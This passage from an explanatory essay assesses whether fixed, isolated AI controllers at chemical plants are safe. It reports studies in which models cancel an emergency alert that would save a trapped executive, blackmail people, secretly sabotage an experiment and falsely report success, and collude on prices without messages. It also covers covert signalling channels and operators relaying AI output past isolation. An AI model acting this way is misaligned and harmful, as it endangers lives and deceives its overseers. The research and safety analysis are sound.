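A more extreme version is closer to physical control. The executive is trapped in a server room where the oxygen level and temperature will kill him. An automatic alert goes to the emergency services, and the model can cancel it. The instructions allow this only for false alarms and warn that cancelling may endanger people in the building. The researchers excluded any model that cancelled more than 1 per cent of alerts when it had no conflict with the executive, to rule out misunderstanding. Ten models remained, and each was run 100 times.

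| Model | Share of runs in which it cancelled the alert |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% |
| GPT-4.5 | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0% |

None of these models changed its weights during the test. The fictional company's mistake was to let the AI switch off the alert, which was in effect a protection layer. The reactor's temperature trip avoids this mistake because the AI cannot reset it. Written rules are a poor substitute for a layer the AI cannot disable. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage, it still resorted to blackmail in 37 per cent of runs, down from 96 per cent.

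Anthropic calls the server-room scenario "extremely contrived". The researchers closed off the harmless options so that a model had to choose between failing at its goal and doing harm. They also put the important facts close together, which may have made the models more likely to use them. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would do this at a real plant. The scenario also doesn't apply to a small network that reads a thermometer, because it has no emails about an executive to act on.

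The control runs matter more for Premise 2. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. Engineers who had tested Claude Opus 4 only under those ordinary conditions would have had no sign that it would resort to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs when conditions changed.

### Results on later models

Anthropic has since largely removed the behaviour from its own models. *Teaching Claude why*, which it published in May 2026, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. This result doesn't cover the emergency alert, and Anthropic acknowledges that its auditing cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use, so good results may overstate how well a model will behave once deployed.

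In a longer account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the behaviour to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, and it did not carry over well when the model had to act as an agent. This is the same kind of fault as the reactor controller's trouble with 375 K, in a much larger model.

Training a model on scenarios like those in a test can make the test weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. Training on thousands of such scenarios, with the model behaving well in each, cut misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding the reasons for behaving well cut it to about 3 per cent. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios and hardly ever blackmailed anyone afterwards, still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Training on conversations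 in which the model advised a person on an ethical problem worked as well as the best of the test-like data with about one twenty-eighth as much material, and the improvement carried over better to other situations.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for new failures in models from six developers. In one fictional scenario, a model working on a research project objects to the next experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run it replaced a data file with zeros, let the experiment finish normally and reported success. It admitted the change only when a colleague asked directly. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did. A controller that hid its interference at the reactor would be harder to catch than one that refused an order, because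 the log would look normal.

These rates can't be used to rank the models, because Lynch and colleagues searched for failures on purpose and adjusted the scenario using only some of the models. They also mention a real incident in which a volunteer rejected a software contribution from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Anthropic's 2025 statement that it knew of no real cases is therefore out of date, at least for this milder kind of coercion.

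### How much testing can establish

Engineers could respond to all these faults by testing for longer. The rule used earlier for the Yokkaichi plant, that the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the time without a failure, shows how far this gets them. If dangerous failures occur independently at a constant hourly rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

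$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To show that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 per hour, the engineers need about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years for one reactor. Even that target allows about one failure in 11 years, close to the one in ten years that the earlier reactor calculation assumed. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 54 years.

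Claude Sonnet 3.7 never cancelled the alert in 100 runs by Anthropic, but by the same rule, its true rate of cancelling in that scenario could still be as high as 3 per cent.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did this kind of calculation at NASA in 1993 for ordinary software, not AI. For a system that may fail on only one in a billion ten-hour missions, they calculated that testing would be expected to take more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, agrees that only fairly modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. A modest level can be enough in a plant with good protection layers, because nobody has to prove the plant's final accident rate by testing the AI alone.

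Using many copies shortens the wait, provided that they meet varied conditions. A hundred reactors can collect 300,000 hours in 125 days. But suppose the controller mishandles a kind of power dip that hits each region once in 20 years on average. If the reactors are in 100 separate regions, there is about an 82 per cent chance that at least one of them meets such a dip during the test. If they are all in one region, the chance is less than 2 per cent, even though the company logs the same 300,000 hours.

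Simulation is faster still. Butler and Finelli note that testing becomes feasible if a system makes decisions rarely and each test runs quickly. A controller that decides every 15 minutes makes 1.2 million decisions in 300,000 hours. A computer that simulates each decision in a tenth of a second can finish them all in about 33 hours. The harder problem is then making the tests realistic, because the formula assumes that the simulated conditions occur as often as they do at the plant. For example, if the simulator doesn't model leaking seals, the tests won't cover how the controller responds to them.

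Simulators can be better at comparing dangers than at measuring them. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used an AI video generator to predict how well robots would cope with various changes, then compared the predictions with tests on real robots. For one robot model, the predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, so the simulator was useful for identifying the hardest changes, but the predicted rates were too low. The simulations also showed that a robot told to handle an unfamiliar object often went for a familiar one instead. Engineers can use results like these to decide what to test on real equipment, but not to certify a failure rate of one in 100,000.

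A company that runs millions of tests may also want an AI to grade them. Lynch and colleagues found that the grader's own preferences can distort the results. They asked models whether another model had followed its instructions, in cases where the other model had refused on ethical grounds. Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly 85.6 per cent of the time when told that the correct answer would help train future models not to refuse, and 16.7 per cent of the time when told it would have the opposite effect. The researchers had chosen topics that Claude models tend to react to strongly, and stricter wording sharply reduced the errors. For a reactor, a simple program that checks the highest temperature in each run would avoid the problem.

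Keeping a model fixed does make its test record more useful, because test hours add up only if they all belong to the same controller. If the weights change every night, last year's 8,760 hours come from a system that no longer exists, and no amount of operation will produce a bound on the failure rate of the one now running. Butler and Finelli similarly argue that a system whose chance of failure varies over time needs even more testing than one whose chance is constant. A fault in a fixed model may still go unnoticed for years, but its owners can learn from those years of operation. They can also test the unusual conditions one by one and expect the results to stay valid.

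The reply holds only between updates. The four years without model-related problems at Yokkaichi cover at least two versions of the model, so strictly they set no bound on either version's failure rate unless someone counts each version's hours separately. Correcting a known fault also restarts the count. If the engineers fix the reactor controller's mistake about leaking seals, they will need another 300,000 hours without a failure to support the same claim about the new version. That would take another 125 days even with 100 reactors running in varied conditions.

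## What restricted communication prevents

Testing covers one controller at a time, but Premise 3 is about a controller's connections to everything around it. Through these connections, failures could spread, systems could coordinate and hostile instructions could arrive. An owner cannot cut them all, because a controller with no inputs or outputs cannot control anything.

### The channels of a physical controller

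Restricted communication means that a system exchanges only specified kinds of data with specified partners. The AI-controlled reactor has six channels.

| Channel | At the reactor | Does the job require it? | What a restriction can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in | The set point, and new versions of the model | Yes, but rarely | Accept only a number between, say, 70 and 85 °C, from a panel on site |
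| Sensor data in | Temperature, pressure and coolant flow | Yes, constantly | Limit it to the reactor's own instruments |
| Commands out | Valve positions | Yes, constantly | Limit how far and how fast the valve moves |
| Messages to other AI systems | Forecasts exchanged with a planning model | Usually not | Close the channel |
| Messages to people | Logs, alarms and explanations | Yes, if people supervise | Allow only readings and fixed alarm codes |
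| Shared physical process | Pressure in a coolant main that also feeds a second reactor | No, but it comes with the equipment | Nothing, unless the owner builds separate pipes |

Restricting data communication does not stop two reactor controllers from affecting each other through a shared coolant main. When the first reactor's valve opens wider, the pressure drops at the second reactor, and the second controller measures the change even if no cable connects the two. A problem at one reactor can therefore spread to the other without any coordination between the controllers. The controllers could also, in principle, use the pressure to signal to each other.

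Such a signal would be very slow. Suppose one controller can push the pressure up or down once every 15 minutes. Each push carries at most one bit, so the channel carries 96 bits a day, or about 12 letters of text. A language model with a billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 billion bits. Sending a copy through the pipe would take

$$\frac{8 \times 10^9}{96} \approx 83\ \text{million days},$$

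or about 230,000 years. Even at one push a second it would take about 250 years. A single bit meaning "now" would get through in 15 minutes, however, provided that both controllers already attached the same meaning to it.

### What a restriction stops

Restricting communication works well against most of the steps in a takeover. A controller whose only outputs are valve positions and ten fixed alarm codes cannot recruit anyone, buy computing power, copy itself to another machine or attack another plant's computers.

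Remote instructions are hard to exclude completely. An outsider cannot send commands to a reactor controller that has no network connection, but a technician still has to install new versions of the model. An attacker who tampers with a new version before the technician collects it can still get instructions into the plant.

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published reports on AI agents that had broken into outside organisations during security tests. In some cases, the agents used connections to networks or to one another that their developers had not meant them to have. The agents did their damage over networks, so the same models could not have done it without network access. But their developers were among the companies best placed to isolate an AI system, and they still overlooked some of the connections.

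A chemical company will probably not do better than an AI laboratory. Suppose that each plant has a 2 per cent chance of an open connection that its owner does not know about, such as a modem that a supplier left behind for maintenance. Among 50 plants, the chance that at least one has such a connection is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%.$$

A small neural network that reads a thermometer and moves a valve will not look for a modem, although an outsider might find it. If the controller is a general-purpose model that can write and run programs, it might find the modem too. Leaving out network hardware is therefore safer than installing it and blocking traffic with software, because an inspector can more easily confirm that a socket is missing than check every rule in a filter.

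### Learning to collude without messages

Premise 3's claim about coordination depends on the assumption that systems need messages to coordinate. Economists have tested this assumption with pricing programs. None of these programs controls a physical process, but the experiments isolate the effect of messages unusually well because the researchers could remove every channel between the programs except prices.

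*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market in which two rival firms each let a learning algorithm set its price. In every round, the algorithms simultaneously chose from 15 prices, knowing only what each firm had charged in the round before. They began by choosing at random and gradually favoured the prices that had earned the most. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they knew nothing about the market in advance.

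The researchers measured the result by how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the level that a monopolist owning both firms would earn:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}.$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm once the algorithms have settled, $\pi^N$ is the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ is the monopoly profit. In the main experiment $\Delta$ was 85 per cent. It was 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

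High prices alone do not prove collusion, since a badly trained algorithm might also overcharge. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round and watched how the other responded. In one common outcome, both firms had been charging 1.78 for a product that cost 1 to make. Under competition, the price would have been about 1.47. After the forced cut, the other algorithm dropped its price to about 1.54. Both then raised their prices again, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the price war left the first algorithm worse off than if it had never cut its price.

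This is how rivals can hold prices up without an agreement. Let $\pi^C$ be a firm's profit per round at the high price, $\pi^D$ its profit in the round when it undercuts its rival, and $\pi^P$ its profit per round in a price war lasting $k$ rounds. If $\delta$ is the value today of a unit of profit in the next round, undercutting does not pay when

$$\pi^D - \pi^C < \sum_{i=1}^{k} \delta^i\,(\pi^C - \pi^P).$$

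Suppose these profits are 10, 14 and 6, and $\delta$ is 0.95. Undercutting gains 4 immediately. A one-round price war costs only 3.8, but a two-round price war costs 7.4, so the threat of two rounds is enough to keep the price high.

The threat of retaliation depends on memory, because an algorithm that has no record of the last round cannot respond to a price cut. Calvano and colleagues found that a memory of one round was enough to sustain the extra profit, and that most of it disappeared when they removed that memory.

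These algorithms learned as they ran, and at a typical setting they took about 850,000 rounds to settle. If an owner trains a controller in isolation and then fixes its weights, the controller cannot learn about its neighbours. That would be a good defence of Premise 3 if controllers always had to learn to collude while running together.

### Collusion between fixed models

Language models do not need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set each firm's price in a similar market. The weights stayed fixed. In each of 300 rounds, a model received its costs, the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits for those rounds, and the notes it had written for itself in the previous round. The researchers told it to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or that its competitor was a computer.

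The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. The first only repeated the importance of profit. The second suggested trying risky or aggressive options and pointed out that undercutting the competitor usually sells more of the product. Prices ended above the competitive level with both sets, but they were clearly higher with the first, where total profits came close to those of a monopoly. A merchant could easily write either set without attaching any importance to the difference in wording.

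The models' notes help to explain the result. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced a model's notes with a warning against price wars and had it set its price again. The warning raised the price by about 5 per cent of the markup a monopolist would add. Notes favouring undercutting lowered it by about the same amount.

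A repeat in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, gave similar results. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites another experiment in which language models with lasting memory ran competing firms and divided the markets among themselves, again without direct messages. Real businesses may give models more ways to communicate than these experiments did. Fish and colleagues mention a test by the company Andon Labs in which language models had additional ways to communicate and used them to collude.

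Fixed weights and a ban on messages did not prevent the models from coordinating. The models did have memory, though, in their notes and in the price history, and these experiments do not show whether they could have colluded without that memory. For the owner of several plants, clearing the controllers' memory may do more to prevent this kind of coordination than disconnecting them from each other.

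### German petrol stations

Some evidence comes from German petrol stations, which have to disclose their prices, so a pricing program can follow every competitor nearby. Software that suppliers describe as AI became widely available to the stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened to the stations' margins, the difference between the price and the cost of the fuel.

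No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in four behaviours: how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to the oil price and to the weather (summarised in Clark and Ershov, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, 2023). They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met the test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

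Stations that adopt new software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. To allow for this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a stand-in for encouragement from the brand's headquarters. They estimate that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent, and only at stations with local competition. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and were then almost 40 per cent higher than in markets where none had. An earlier working paper by Assad put the two increases at 9 and 28 per cent, so the size of the increases is less certain than the overall pattern.

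After adoption, stations in these markets were also more likely to cut prices immediately in response to a competitor's cut, but no more likely to follow an increase. This resembles the punishments in the simulations.

The German case is weaker evidence against Premise 3 than the experiments, because nobody knows whether competing stations used the same supplier. Clark and Ershov point out that a supplier whose software pools its customers' data could coordinate them as a hub, which would be a form of communication. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any supplier or petrol brand in the study.

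They point out that competition authorities mostly look for explicit communication between firms, so in most countries a company that independently adopts such software breaks no rule, even if prices rise. An inspector who only checks that two controllers exchange no messages could likewise miss coordination between them.

### What could take the place of a price

In all these markets, every competitor could see and change the price, and their profits depended on it. Physical controllers would need a quantity with the same properties, and some memory of its past values.

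Two AI controllers that cannot exchange messages could still coordinate through grid frequency. Suppose each runs one of the two power stations that supply an island. The frequency drops whenever people use more power than the stations produce, and both stations have to measure it to do their jobs. The grid company pays for correcting a drop, and pays more for a deep one, so both stations earn more if both wait before responding. A station that responds early takes a small payment for itself, but its rival can retaliate by responding even earlier for the next few hours, until neither earns much. The two controllers might then settle on waiting, and the frequency would spend more time near the level at which automatic devices disconnect customers to protect the grid.

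The example is invented, and none of these studies tested physical controllers. The scenario would also be much harder to produce on a continental grid, where one station barely changes the frequency and no station can tell which of its hundreds of competitors responded early.

The reactor controllers on the shared coolant main have no incentive to coordinate if the engineers score each one only on its own vessel's temperature. Neither controller's score then depends on what the other does, except that both need enough coolant. The danger would increase if the company scored both on something they influence together, such as the site's monthly pumping bill.

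Engineers can look for such coordination before installation with the method from the pricing experiments. They run both controllers on a simulator, force one to act differently for a few minutes, and check whether the other responds in a way its own vessel does not require. Clark and Ershov propose that competition authorities test pricing software in simulated scenarios for the same purpose.

### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

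Drexler, who proposed treating AI as a set of services, argues that people can prevent AI systems from colluding even if the systems are far more capable than humans. He made this argument in a 2019 report and again in the essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He is mainly thinking of systems that answer questions. If several systems propose answers and others look for mistakes, people can use the results without trusting any single system, as long as the systems do not work together to deceive them.

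He lists conditions that make collusion harder. The pricing studies allow a rough test of each.

| Condition that should disrupt collusion | What the pricing studies found |
|---|---|
| Many systems | The gain in profit fell from 85 to 56 per cent between two firms and four |
| One defector is enough to spoil it | In small German markets, margins rose only if every station adopted |
| Systems with different histories and opposed aims | Unequal costs reduced the gain only to a limited extent, but the firms still shared an interest in high prices |
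| Limited communication | Collusion survived with no channel except the price |
| Single decisions that others cannot observe | Without memory of past prices, most of the gain disappeared |
| Little shared knowledge of the situation | Language models colluded without knowing that their competitor was a computer |

Limiting communication did little by itself to prevent collusion in these studies, but Drexler does not rely on it alone. He lists repeated decisions with observable actions as a condition that helps collusion, and the simulated firms met that condition. The studies therefore fit his list fairly well. They mainly weaken the simpler claim in Premise 3 that isolation is enough.

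Drexler's argument is harder to apply to physical control. A system that answers questions can start afresh each time and never learn what the other systems said. Controllers that share a coolant main or a power grid repeatedly act on something they all measure, so the last two conditions in the table are difficult to arrange. Drexler also suggests that using a fixed model on a series of problems makes its decisions in effect independent of history, but this is true only if nobody gives the model that history. In the experiment, GPT-4's weights were fixed, but it could read its notes and 100 rounds of prices.

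The owner can still try to prevent coordination by removing one of the other conditions it depends on. If coordination requires every controller to take part, replacing one AI controller with a conventional PID loop might be enough to stop it. Using models from different developers might also help, though less reliably, since Fish and colleagues found that their results held when the competing firms used different pricing agents.

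Drexler's critics doubt that any such arrangement would hold against systems much more capable than people, because those systems could all gain by cooperating and might find a way to do so that the designers had missed. The pricing studies cannot settle this dispute, but they show that systems can cooperate without great capability in a favourable setting, since Calvano's algorithms were little more than tables of numbers.

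### Operators as a channel

The people who supervise a controller read its reports and can do things it cannot. Suppose the AI cannot reset the reactor's temperature trip, but it reports that the trip's thermometer is reading ten degrees too high and recommends a reset. If the operator believes the report, she resets the trip for it. A controller whose own thermometer was faulty could make the same recommendation without meaning to deceive her, and the reset would be just as dangerous.

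A system's description of itself is also weak evidence of what it will do. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4 whether using it to help set prices would lead a seller to collude with others. It said no, although GPT-4 had kept prices above the competitive level in their experiment. A merchant who asked the same question and believed the answer could still overcharge customers without meaning to.

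People tend to trust a system more when it has a good record, as the staff at Yokkaichi did. Suppose a controller reports 100 faults a year and is right about 99 of them. Checking every report will seem a waste of time to the operator, but if she stops, she will act on a false report about once a year. If she compares each report with a separate gauge that is wrong once in 100 times, and the two errors are independent, she will act on a false report about once a century. The gauge needs its own wiring, because a screen that shows only what the AI passes on will repeat the AI's mistake.

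Operators can also pass messages between AI systems that are not connected to each other. An engineer who does not understand an alarm might copy the controller's log into a chatbot on her office computer, then type the set point it suggests into the control panel. A filter on the plant's network could not block this exchange.

Owners can narrow this channel by allowing the controller to send only readings and fixed alarm codes, which limits its ability to persuade anyone. But an operator who sees an unfamiliar valve movement may need an explanation to judge whether it is a fault, so this restriction also makes it harder for her to supervise the controller. A company that wants to keep the explanations could instead require a second person to check the reactor's separate instruments before anyone resets a trip or overrides an alarm.

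## Hidden connections between separately controlled systems

Equipment shared by two plants can spread a failure from one to the other, even if no operator carries messages between them. A hidden coupling is a dependence between systems that their designers did not know about or did not model. It can make several controllers fail together even though each one is fixed, isolated and working as intended.

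### Three controllers on one water main

Suppose that three reactors draw cooling water from one main, and that the controller at each reactor can speed up or slow down a pump to hold the main at its target pressure. The three controllers are identical, and none of them has any information about the others. Once a minute, each reads the pressure and corrects a share $k$ of the error it sees. If $e_t$ is the error in minute $t$ and $n$ controllers act on it at once, the next error is

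$$e_{t+1} = e_t - nk\,e_t = (1 - nk)\,e_t.$$

With $k = 0.8$, an error of 1 bar develops as follows:

| Controllers | Multiplier | After 1 minute | After 2 minutes | After 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.36 | −0.22 |
| 3 | −1.4 | −1.4 | 1.96 | −2.74 |

Two controllers together apply 1.6 times the correction needed, so they overshoot, but the error still shrinks. Three apply 2.4 times the correction needed, and the error grows with each swing. An error of 0.1 bar would reach nearly 3 bar after ten minutes if the pumps could keep up. In practice the pumps would reach their limits first, and the pressure at all three reactors would keep swinging between the extremes.

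Each controller passed its test because the engineers tested it on a main with no other pump. The error shrinks only while $nk$ is below 2, so a controller with $k = 0.8$ performs very well alone but fails in a group of three. Training could make this worse. A learning algorithm that rewards fast correction on a simulator with one pump will push $k$ close to 1, and then two controllers are enough to keep the pressure swinging indefinitely.

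The example assumes that all three controllers read the pressure before any correction takes effect. If they took turns and each saw the result of the previous correction, one round would leave $0.2^3 = 0.008$ of the error. So the same three controllers can be unstable or work very well depending on their timing, and someone who did not know about the shared main would have no reason to check that timing.

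### Solar inverters at 50.2 hertz

Power grids have produced several real cases of this kind. In each of the four that follow, ordinary devices reacted in the same way to something they all measured, such as the grid's frequency or voltage. None of the four involved AI.

The European grid runs at 50 hertz, and its frequency rises when power stations produce more than people use. From the mid-2000s, German rules required small solar installations to disconnect immediately if the frequency went above 50.2 hertz. The inverter, which converts the panels' direct current to the grid's alternating current, disconnected them. The rule did no harm while there was little solar power, but by 2011 the panels with this setting could produce several times the 3,000 megawatts that the continental grid kept in fast reserve for sudden losses. On a sunny day, a slight surplus of power could have made them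 all disconnect at once and left a shortage much larger than the reserve.

This never caused a blackout. Engineers noticed the danger, and in 2012 the German government ordered changes to more than 300,000 installations so that their inverters would reduce output gradually or disconnect at different frequencies.

The engineers could read the dangerous threshold in the rule. A neural network might also shut something down at 50.2 hertz, but its threshold would be spread across its weights, and it might be one that nobody chose. Every copy of the network would have the same threshold. Someone would have to test the network at closely spaced frequencies to find it, then consider what would happen if thousands of copies reacted together.

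### The British power cut of 2019

At 16:52 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Such strikes are routine, and the grid's protection cleared the fault within 80 milliseconds. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, reconstructs what followed in its *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020).

| What happened | Generation lost |
|---|---|
| Small local generators detected a shift in the voltage and disconnected | About 150 MW |
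| The voltage control at the Hornsea offshore wind farm became unstable | 737 MW |
| Speed sensors on a steam turbine at Little Barford disagreed, and it shut down | 244 MW |
| The frequency fell faster than 0.125 hertz per second, and more small generators disconnected | 350 to 430 MW |
| About a minute later, a gas turbine at Little Barford shut down because of high steam pressure | 210 MW |
| The frequency reached 49 hertz, and still more small generators probably disconnected | About 200 MW |

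The first losses at Hornsea and Little Barford came to 981 megawatts, just within the 1,000 megawatts that the system operator held reserves to cover. The small generators raised the total to about 1,500. Many of them used an old setting meant to detect when a generator has been cut off from the main grid. They had not been cut off, so Ofgem calls the disconnection of the 350 to 430 megawatts unnecessary. The operator could only estimate this figure because it has no live measurements from generators of this size.

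When the frequency dropped below 48.8 hertz, an automatic protection layer disconnected 1.15 million customers, or 892 megawatts of demand, to save the rest of the grid. But demand on the transmission system fell by only 350 megawatts, less than half that amount, which suggests that another 550 megawatts of small generators dropped out at the same time. Ofgem could not explain why they did. The layer did stop the fall in frequency, and everyone had power again within 45 minutes.

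The railways took much longer to recover, although most trains never lost their power supply. According to the Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020), 29 trains of two related types shut down within 200 milliseconds of the frequency reaching 49 hertz. The relevant standard allows a frequency as low as 47 hertz, but a note in it permits trains to disconnect below 49 hertz, and the manufacturer, Siemens, had programmed these trains to do so.

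Drivers restarted seven of the trains. The other 22 stayed locked until a technician arrived with a laptop, and there were not enough technicians. Railway companies cancelled 371 services completely and 220 in part.

Siemens added the lock for safety. With the older software, a driver could restart a train after a serious fault without knowing what the fault was, and might make it worse. Under the new version, only a technician could unlock the train, and Siemens counted low supply frequency as a serious fault. The rail regulator points out that most such faults affect one train at a time, but a drop in frequency reaches every train at once, and trains with the same software respond in the same way. Siemens accepted that a temporary drop should not have caused a permanent lock.

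Differences between trains limited the damage. Most other types kept running through the same 33 seconds of low frequency. Siemens was also installing the new version gradually, so some trains still had the older software, which a driver could reset. If it had updated the whole fleet in one night, all 29 trains would probably have needed a technician.

### Data centres in Virginia

On 10 July 2024, data centres using about 1,500 megawatts disconnected from the grid in Virginia within 90 seconds. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, attributes this to two incompatible automatic rules.

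Under the first rule, switches at each end of a 230-kilovolt line automatically reconnected it after a fault, up to three times, in case the fault had cleared. This time a failed lightning arrester had caused a permanent fault, so each attempt made the voltage in the area dip again. The voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, for less than a tenth of a second each time.

The data centres' batteries can easily bridge one short dip, but under the second rule, many data centres switch to their own backup supply after three dips within about a minute and stay on it until a person reconnects them. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand disconnected at that moment and did not return for hours.

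Each rule made sense to the people who set it. Retrying a line restores it quickly if the fault was brief, and counting dips protects computers from an unreliable supply. But together, the rules meant that a permanent fault on one line could cause enough dips to disconnect every nearby data centre whose limit was three.

When customers disconnect, the grid's frequency and voltage rise, whereas in Britain the frequency fell. Neither reached a dangerous level in 2024. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, reports a similar event in February 2025 and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. In the 2026 event, a line failure caused data centres using 2,970 megawatts to disconnect. This raised the voltage, and the disturbance caused a second group using 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM puts the overall loss at about 3,800 megawatts, the largest of its kind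 in its history, but operators rebalanced the system within nine minutes. Some of these data centres may well have been running AI models, but ordinary power and switching gear disconnected them.

### The Iberian blackout

The Virginia cascade stopped after its second wave, but one in Spain on 28 April 2025 continued until mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first driven by high voltage.

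Voltage on a grid depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Generators can hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. If one disconnects because the voltage is too high, the grid loses that absorption, and the voltage rises further for the generators that remain.

According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), 355 megawatts of generation disconnected near Granada at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz nineteen seconds later, and 928 megawatts more across five provinces one second after that. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected.

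A simple model shows why some cascades end and others do not. Let $r$ be the number of megawatts that disconnect because of each megawatt lost in the wave before. A first loss of $x$ then leads to a total of

$$x(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{x}{1-r} \quad \text{if } r < 1.$$

If $r$ is 1 or more, the cascade continues until nothing is left to disconnect. The second wave in Virginia was about 0.37 times the size of the first, while the recorded losses in Spain grew. The comparison is rough, because $r$ changes as the voltage rises and because earlier losses did not cause all the later ones.

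The panel found no single cause. Many renewable generators could not adjust their reactive power in response to voltage, and some conventional ones did not control it as well as they should have. Operators had to connect large voltage-reducing coils by hand, and only about 58 per cent of the coils' capacity was connected at 12:32. Many protection settings did not meet the requirements or did not suit the system. As in Britain, automatic protection disconnected customers, but it was designed for low frequency and could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

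According to the trade site Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 megawatts and Portugal 5,900 in the blackout, and restoring power took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. More than 50 million people live in the affected area. The blackout fell well short of catastrophic harm because it lasted hours rather than weeks. Elsewhere in Europe, only a small area of France had a significant disturbance.

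### Driverless taxis in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 customers, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended its service.

The company said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation before going ahead. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

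Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 cars each need help once every ten hours, and that each request takes two minutes to answer. Ten members of staff can answer 300 requests an hour, three times the usual demand. If a power cut makes each car ask for help once an hour, the staff fall behind by 700 requests every hour. Human override looked reliable when one car had a problem, but now all the cars need the same ten people at once. The same thing happened to the technicians with laptops on the British railway.

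The case is evidence that copies of the same software make the same requests when conditions change for all of them at once. It does not support isolation, because a car with no connection would have had to make the decision alone or stay where it was. Waymo's remedy, sending its cars more information about power cuts so that they would need less help, also depends on the connection.

### Common-cause failure

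The earlier accident estimate for the reactor assumed that the temperature trip and the relief valve fail independently. Some causes could disable both. For example, a sticky by-product might coat the trip's thermometer, so that it reads too low, and also clog the valve. Let each layer fail in a share $p = 0.01$ of the emergencies in which the plant needs it, and let a share $\beta = 0.1$ of those failures come from a cause that disables both layers. The chance that both fail is then

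$$\beta p + \left[(1-\beta)p\right]^2 = 0.001 + 0.009^2 \approx 0.00108,$$

compared with 0.0001 if they were independent. The accident rate rises from one in 100,000 years to about one in 9,000. Across 1,000 such reactors, that means an accident roughly every nine years instead of one a century.

Adding a third layer hardly helps if the same causes disable it too, because the term $\beta p = 0.001$ remains. Reducing the share of failures that have a common cause from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would help much more, cutting the chance of a double failure to about 0.0002.

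The effect on separate plants can be far greater. Suppose three controllers each fail dangerously on one day in 10,000. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail on a given day is one in a trillion. If a tenth of the failures come from a cause that affects all three plants, the chance is about one in 100,000, or ten million times higher.

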